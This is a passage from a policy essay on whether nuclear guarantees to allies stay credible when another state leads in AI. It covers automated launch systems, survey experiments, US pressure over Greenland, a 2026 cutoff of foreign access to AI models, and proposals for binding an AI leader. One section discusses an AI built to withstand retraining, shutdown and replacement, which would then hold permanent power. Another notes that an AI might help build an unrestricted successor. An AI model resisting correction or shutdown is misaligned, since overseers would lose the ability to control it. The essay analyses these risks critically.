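A protector could try to make its promise believable by letting a computer carry it out. Goldstein and Salib discuss several ways a nuclear power might protect its ability to retaliate against a state that leads in AI. It could let more officials order a launch, so that killing the president would not prevent one. It could build a system that fires unless someone sends a coded signal at regular intervals. It could also threaten to set off a hidden stockpile and cause a nuclear winter. Goldstein and Salib call these strategies "extraordinarily dangerous."

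All of these measures are meant for a country's own defense, as was the Soviet Union's Perimeter system. It monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. To protect an ally, a system would have to respond to an attack on another country, possibly a non-nuclear attack.

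The best evidence on whether such threats would be believable comes from experiments in which an attacker makes an automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, humans kept control of the launch. In the other, an AI system would fire automatically if Russia's early-warning system detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence had confirmed that this system was on.

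| Sample | Believed chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, against 10.9% for the other |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No statistically significant difference |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | About 39% for both threats | Support about 9 points lower with automation |

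The second public experiment and the one with members of Parliament left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Each member of Parliament saw both versions in random order, while each member of the public saw only one.

The politicians' answers are puzzling, because automation made them less willing to defy Russia but did not make them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer. They may also have thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down from an unprecedented threat.

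Automation was far from decisive, since 42 to 47 percent of the public in the first experiment still supported defying Russia. The respondents also knew that the system was on, which a real government would have trouble proving. In an earlier version of the study, Schwartz and Horowitz compared both threats with a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Members of Parliament put the chance of nuclear use at about 34 percent after that warning, so making the threat explicit raised their estimate more than automating it did.

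The results are worrying for allies because they suggest that an attacker could use automation to discourage NATO from keeping its promise to Estonia. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) stress this offensive use in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. They also expect automation to make deterrent threats more credible, but they did not test a protector that used it to defend an ally.

A false alarm could start a war that nobody wanted. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to pass the warning on. An automated launch system might leave no one in a position to make that decision. Engineers would also have little real data to train it on, because no two nuclear powers have ever used nuclear weapons against each other.

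Suppose such a system has a 0.5 percent chance each year of causing a nuclear war by mistake. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one such war is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5 percent. If the protector would lose 1,000 points in a nuclear war, its expected loss is about 95 points, almost five times the 20 points at which it values the ally. Turning the system on only in a crisis would reduce the danger, but a human would then have to decide to turn it on, and the attacker could doubt that anyone would.

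Hacking is especially dangerous for a protector that is behind in AI, because its opponent may be much better at breaking into computers. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames in which some teams had found a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of those teams launched a nuclear attack. A protector that automated its arsenal to make up for its lag could give the AI leader a new target to hack.

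Automating launches would also go against the public commitments that the United States, Britain, France and China have made, in some form, to human control of nuclear weapons. Russia has made no such commitment. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that, as far as was known, President Trump had not rescinded President Biden's understanding with Xi Jinping on the subject. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes a growing international consensus that machines must never replace human judgment in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

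### Demands too small for a nuclear war

A state that leads in AI might avoid testing the nuclear guarantee by keeping each demand too small to be worth a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how such a state could build up overwhelming economic and conventional military power and use it to win one concession at a time. Automated attacks that are hard to trace could slow its rivals' industry and military research, making each new concession easier to win.

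Used against an ally, this could do more damage than the loss of a few reefs. The leader might first ask the ally to cancel a military exercise, then to move a radar, then to buy the leader's network equipment, and finally to send a foreign brigade home. No president would risk losing a city over a radar, but without the radar and the brigade, the protector would find it harder to defend the ally later, so the ally would have given up part of the guarantee.

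The state leading in AI could not be sure how far to push its demands. The essay points out that it is hard to predict when a demand will become serious enough for nuclear war, because a government's reaction may depend on domestic politics, fear of losing power or even personal honor. A president might accept several humiliations and then overreact to a minor one. Fearon doubts that AI could solve this problem, arguing that predicting whether a war would turn nuclear takes more information than any system could collect.

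Delaney similarly points out that nobody has specified exactly what a Russian aircraft or drone would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that NATO would never respond. A lagging protector could answer small demands with small penalties, such as sanctions or extra patrols, to show that it might resist larger demands.

AI could also make the state that leads in it too confident. The Arms Control Association quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who led the Pentagon's AI center, as warning that systems combining many sources of data "may create false confidence" in what leaders think they know. A government whose software gave it a convincing but wrong account of the protector's intentions might go further than the protector would tolerate without realizing it.

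The ally might also give in without any threat of war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that a Russia without advanced AI would lose its economic influence and be left with only its nuclear weapons, which are of little use in everyday diplomacy. A protector that had fallen far behind could have the same trouble with its allies. They would need the leader's chips and models every day, but would need the protector's nuclear weapons only if there were a war. An allied government could therefore accept the leader's terms on trade, technology and foreign bases while still believing that its protector would defend it against an invasion.

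## When the AI leader is itself the protector

American allies do not yet have to choose between the country that builds the best AI and the country that protects them, because the United States does both. If the American lead grew large enough to change military and economic power, Russia and China would probably find the nuclear guarantee more believable. But the guarantee would not protect an ally against the United States itself. The two fears Snyder attributes to allies, abandonment and entrapment, concern what a protector will do in a conflict with another country. An ally whose protector leads in AI may also have to fear the protector's own demands.

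In the earlier formula, a guarantee deters an attacker that thinks the protector is likely enough to fight. If the protector is itself the attacker, that likelihood is zero, and the ally has to look for help elsewhere. Neither Britain nor France is likely to risk nuclear war with the United States over another country's territory. Britain also draws its submarine missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy.

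### American pressure on Denmark over Greenland

President Trump has wanted to acquire Greenland since at least 2019. The island has about 56,000 people and belongs to Denmark, a NATO member, though it runs most of its own affairs. In his second term Trump threatened to seize it, according to ABC News' *Trump signs US-Denmark-Greenland agreement to bolster Arctic security after prolonged tensions* (2026). He said the United States had to take Greenland to keep Russia or China from doing so. He said he preferred a deal, but "one way or the other, we're going to have Greenland."

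In January 2026 several European countries sent small military teams to Greenland. Trump threatened those countries and Denmark with tariffs of 10 percent, rising to 25 percent in June, unless they agreed to an American purchase of the island. On January 21 he said he would not use force, and he dropped the tariff threat the same day after meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte.

Denmark refused to give up Greenland but kept negotiating. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen warned that an American takeover would mean the end of the alliance, and Denmark's European partners held more exercises in Greenland and gave it more money. Denmark did not try to send American forces away. Its parliament had voted in 2025 to allow US bases on Danish soil.

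The United States, Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement on September 22, 2026. Trump had announced it earlier, saying it gave the United States "permanent control over security, and all other needs" in Greenland, according to CBS News' *Denmark and Greenland leaders cautiously optimistic after security deal with U.S* (2026). Denmark and Greenland replied that they had not ceded sovereignty (The Irish Times' *Greenland and Denmark say US deal does not cede territory's sovereignty* (2026)).

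The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* supports them. It reaffirms Danish sovereignty and recognizes the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. It also lets the United States expand its base at Pituffik, open defense areas at two other named sites and propose more. If the parties cannot agree on a new area within 90 days, the question goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers, and the relevant article provides no further step. The agreement would still apply if Greenland became independent. At the signing, Trump did not answer when reporters asked whether he had given up on acquiring the island.

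The United States gained military access in Greenland, but it could probably have gotten much of that access by asking. After 1945 it had thousands of soldiers at 17 bases and installations there, and it now has about 200 at one base. Trump did not get ownership, perhaps because of European resistance, falling stock markets in January or opposition in Congress. AI played no visible part, so the case shows that a protector may threaten an ally, but not that an AI lead would make the threat work.

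### Who can cut off an ally's AI

An AI leader could put pressure on an ally by restricting its access to models, cloud computing or chips, without using tariffs or troops. American developers run their best models on servers they control, and can close a customer's account. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide much of the cloud computing that allies use, and they must obey American law. The US government can also restrict chip exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let 18 close partners import advanced chips fairly freely while capping sales to most other countries, including Poland. The Trump administration rescinded it that May. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* (2025), warned that no country should be too sure of its place in the next such ranking.

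The US government used this power over models in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a June 12 order that barred every foreign national from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. It covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

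Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on June 30 and that Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, went first to a set of American organizations, while Anthropic and the government were still discussing access for foreign partners. Anthropic disputes Fortune's account that the flaw that prompted the order exposed Mythos's cyber capabilities, and says several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities.

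Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* treats the June order as part of a pattern. When Anthropic announced a limited release of Mythos in April, its first list of users included no foreign companies or governments, and Washington intervened when the company wanted to expand access. By late May, a handful of American firms had a two-month head start. Leicht calls the April model Mythos 5, but Anthropic did not release that version until June 9. Allies were not completely shut out, since the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch.

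*Cut Off*, another 2026 essay by Leicht, gives three reasons to expect tighter limits on access. First, developers want to keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals and stop competitors from copying a model by training on its answers. Second, developers are short of computing power, so each new customer takes capacity from another. Third, a government that controls access for security reasons may start using that control to win disputes over trade or other matters.

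The June order was a security measure, but it is good evidence that Washington can cut off allies within hours. How much a cutoff would hurt depends on the task. A bank defending against attackers who use the newest model may need that model immediately, while a ministry translating documents could switch to an older model or a Chinese one such as Kimi K3.

Leicht's main remedy is for an ally to offer American companies cheap energy for data centers in return for a contractual right to their best models. A company that broke the contract could be left with an expensive data center and no electricity. If Washington ordered the companies to cut off access, they would have a reason to lobby against the order. But Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes the link between building AI infrastructure and cyber defense as weak, and warns that siding with a superpower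 does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

### Forethought's plan for middle powers

Forethought, an organization that researches the transition to advanced AI, has proposed a two-stage plan for "middle powers," mainly rich democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. The plan assumes that American companies will probably develop superintelligence, and that the United States could then produce up to 99 percent of the world's output.

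The United States needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China, and Forethought wants them to insist on access to frontier AI in return. Their strongest leverage is the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Taiwan manufactures most of the best chips. Allies could also host data centers, buy shares in AI companies, and build factories and robots that make AI more useful. If Washington still refused access, they could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

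Forethought also suggests that allies demand "kill switches" on American data centers. These would let the allies destroy the data centers if the United States accepted the chips, developed superintelligence and then stopped sharing it.

The threat to turn to China has the same weakness as a nuclear guarantee, because carrying it out could hurt the ally more than giving in would. Japan would strengthen the country it most wants protection from and might also lose the American guarantee. Forethought admits that the idea is far outside current politics. The threat would be more believable from a country that China does not menace, or after a complete cutoff that left an ally with little to lose. Destroying American data centers would be an attack on the ally's own protector, and Washington would have to agree to make it possible.

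Allies' leverage may run out, so Forethought wants them to use it early to get a lasting promise from the United States to build superintelligence that refuses to attack middle powers or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else, but its AI would not help it subdue middle powers.

Forethought's main objection to its own plan is that a binding version would require an "insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI." The refusal would have to survive every attempt to get around it, including retraining the AI, switching it off, replacing it with a stronger one or bombing the data centers it runs on. An AI that could withstand all this would permanently hold political and military power. Allies would also have trouble verifying the arrangement, because besides inspecting how a company trained the AI, they would have to know whether people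 and other AI systems could overpower it. Forethought compares this to predicting who would win a civil war.

A mistake in the AI's rules would also be dangerous for allies. If the system classified a strike on Russian missile launchers as aggression, it might refuse to help defend Poland. Forethought expects that governments would hand over control gradually, with no clear point at which they could no longer take it back. In the meantime, allies could ask to see the rules that govern AI in the US government and press for military systems that obey international law. These steps would be easier to reverse than handing over control, but that also means a later administration could undo them.

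### Whether a leader can bind itself

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that a frightened rival does not start a preventive war. Allies are much less likely to attack the United States, so it has less reason to make sacrifices to reassure them. A promise not to threaten a country's survival also would not have covered Greenland, since Denmark would still exist without it. But the United States would face much the same obstacles in making a promise believable to allies.

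One option is a costly signal of the kind Fuhrmann and Sechser studied in alliances. For example, a president could bind America with a public promise to respect other countries' sovereignty. Patell and Guest identify two problems with such signals.

The power-shift problem is that losses large enough to restrain a state today may be too small to restrain it once AI has made it much stronger. Suppose the United States would gain 10 points by seizing an ally's territory but lose 30 in trade and reputation, so it keeps its promise to protect the ally. If an AI lead raises the gain to 50 and cuts the loss to 20, because the United States no longer needs the ally's trade, it has a reason to break that promise.

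The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions can change, because new leaders take office or power changes the current ones. If each president has an independent 90 percent chance of being restrained, the chance that five in a row are restrained is 59 percent.

Spending money to look peaceful does not solve either problem. If avoiding a preventive war is worth 20 points to a restrained America but 100 to an aggressive one that plans to dominate its rivals later, the aggressive government would pay any price that the restrained one would. Rivals therefore cannot tell from the payment which government they face.

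Patell and Guest think it is more promising for the United States to put up a deposit that it would lose if it broke its word. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked someone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The host could be an ally, and Leicht's data centers would work partly in this way. But losing the chips might matter little to the United States if it had become enormously rich, and as the AI leader it might be able to take them back by force.

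A foreclosure guarantee would go further and remove the ability to attack. The United States might build AI that lacks dangerous capabilities or always refuses to use them against other countries. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and foreign inspectors would have to check the known systems and rule out secret ones. An AI that refuses to attack might still help with research that leads to new weapons, or help build a successor without the restriction.

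Patell and Guest accept that no available measure would fully reassure a rival certain of American dominance and hostile intentions. They are more hopeful about a rival unsure of both, because several modest measures might be enough to keep it from starting a war. This is less comforting for allies, who, as Healey observed, need more convincing than adversaries do.

### Guarantees built into chips

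*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes adding a tamper-resistant processor to AI chips that could prove how a chip was used, or block certain uses. Participating states would jointly approve changes to the rules the processor enforces, so the leader could not rewrite them alone. The leader could manufacture chips without the processor, but that would take time, giving the others a chance to react.

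In one of the two kinds of "sovereignty guarantee" the paper describes, a state promises not to develop technology that would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. This would help those nuclear powers and the allies they protect. It would not help the promising state's own allies against that state, because the deterrent those allies rely on belongs to it.

The other is a promise not to deploy powerful non-nuclear weapons for attack, which could protect countries that have no nuclear weapons. The hardware might verify, for example, that the AI controlling a drone would defend territory but refuse to join an invasion. The paper calls this one of its most speculative ideas. Defending a country can require strikes on enemy soil, so negotiators would have to decide which strikes to allow, and the drone's AI would have to recognize them during a war.

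Neither guarantee would stop the leader from withholding models or chips. The paper's alternative is to preserve a balance of power, for instance by placing copies of the leading models on other states' protected chips, where the models' owner could not take them back. This would address the problem allies faced in June 2026 more directly than a promise about weapons. But the leader would have to give up much of its advantage, and according to the paper, leaders would probably prefer sovereignty guarantees. Countries that are behind have a reason to bargain early, before the gap in wealth and technology leaves them with little to offer.

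### Why a leader might leave its allies alone

The United States may have little to gain from dominating its allies. In Forethought's optimistic case, controlling other nations is not an important American goal, and America could be rich and secure without it. Friendly countries buy its AI, provide bases near its rivals and support it diplomatically. Conquest or constant threats would put this at risk. Even a state strong enough to ignore everyone else might prefer being admired to ruling "as a tyrannical global hegemon," as Patell and Guest put it. Restraint would also make it easier for allies to grant small requests, because they would have less reason to fear that each concession would bring another demand, a problem Sechser called Goliath's Curse.

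This argument explains why the United States has usually bargained with its allies, and it fits the agreement on Greenland, under which Washington got bases without seizing the island. It does not explain why Trump made the threats. He put the alliance at risk over Greenland even though the United States already had a base there and a right to defend it. A leader may value ownership for its own sake, or expect an ally to give in before the dispute does serious harm.

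Allies can give the United States more to lose from coercing them by supplying things it would struggle to replace, but this protection may weaken as AI and robots make those things easier to produce in America. The United States can also make demands of allies because they have something useful. Trump wanted Greenland partly because of its location, and the agreement provides for American missile defenses there.
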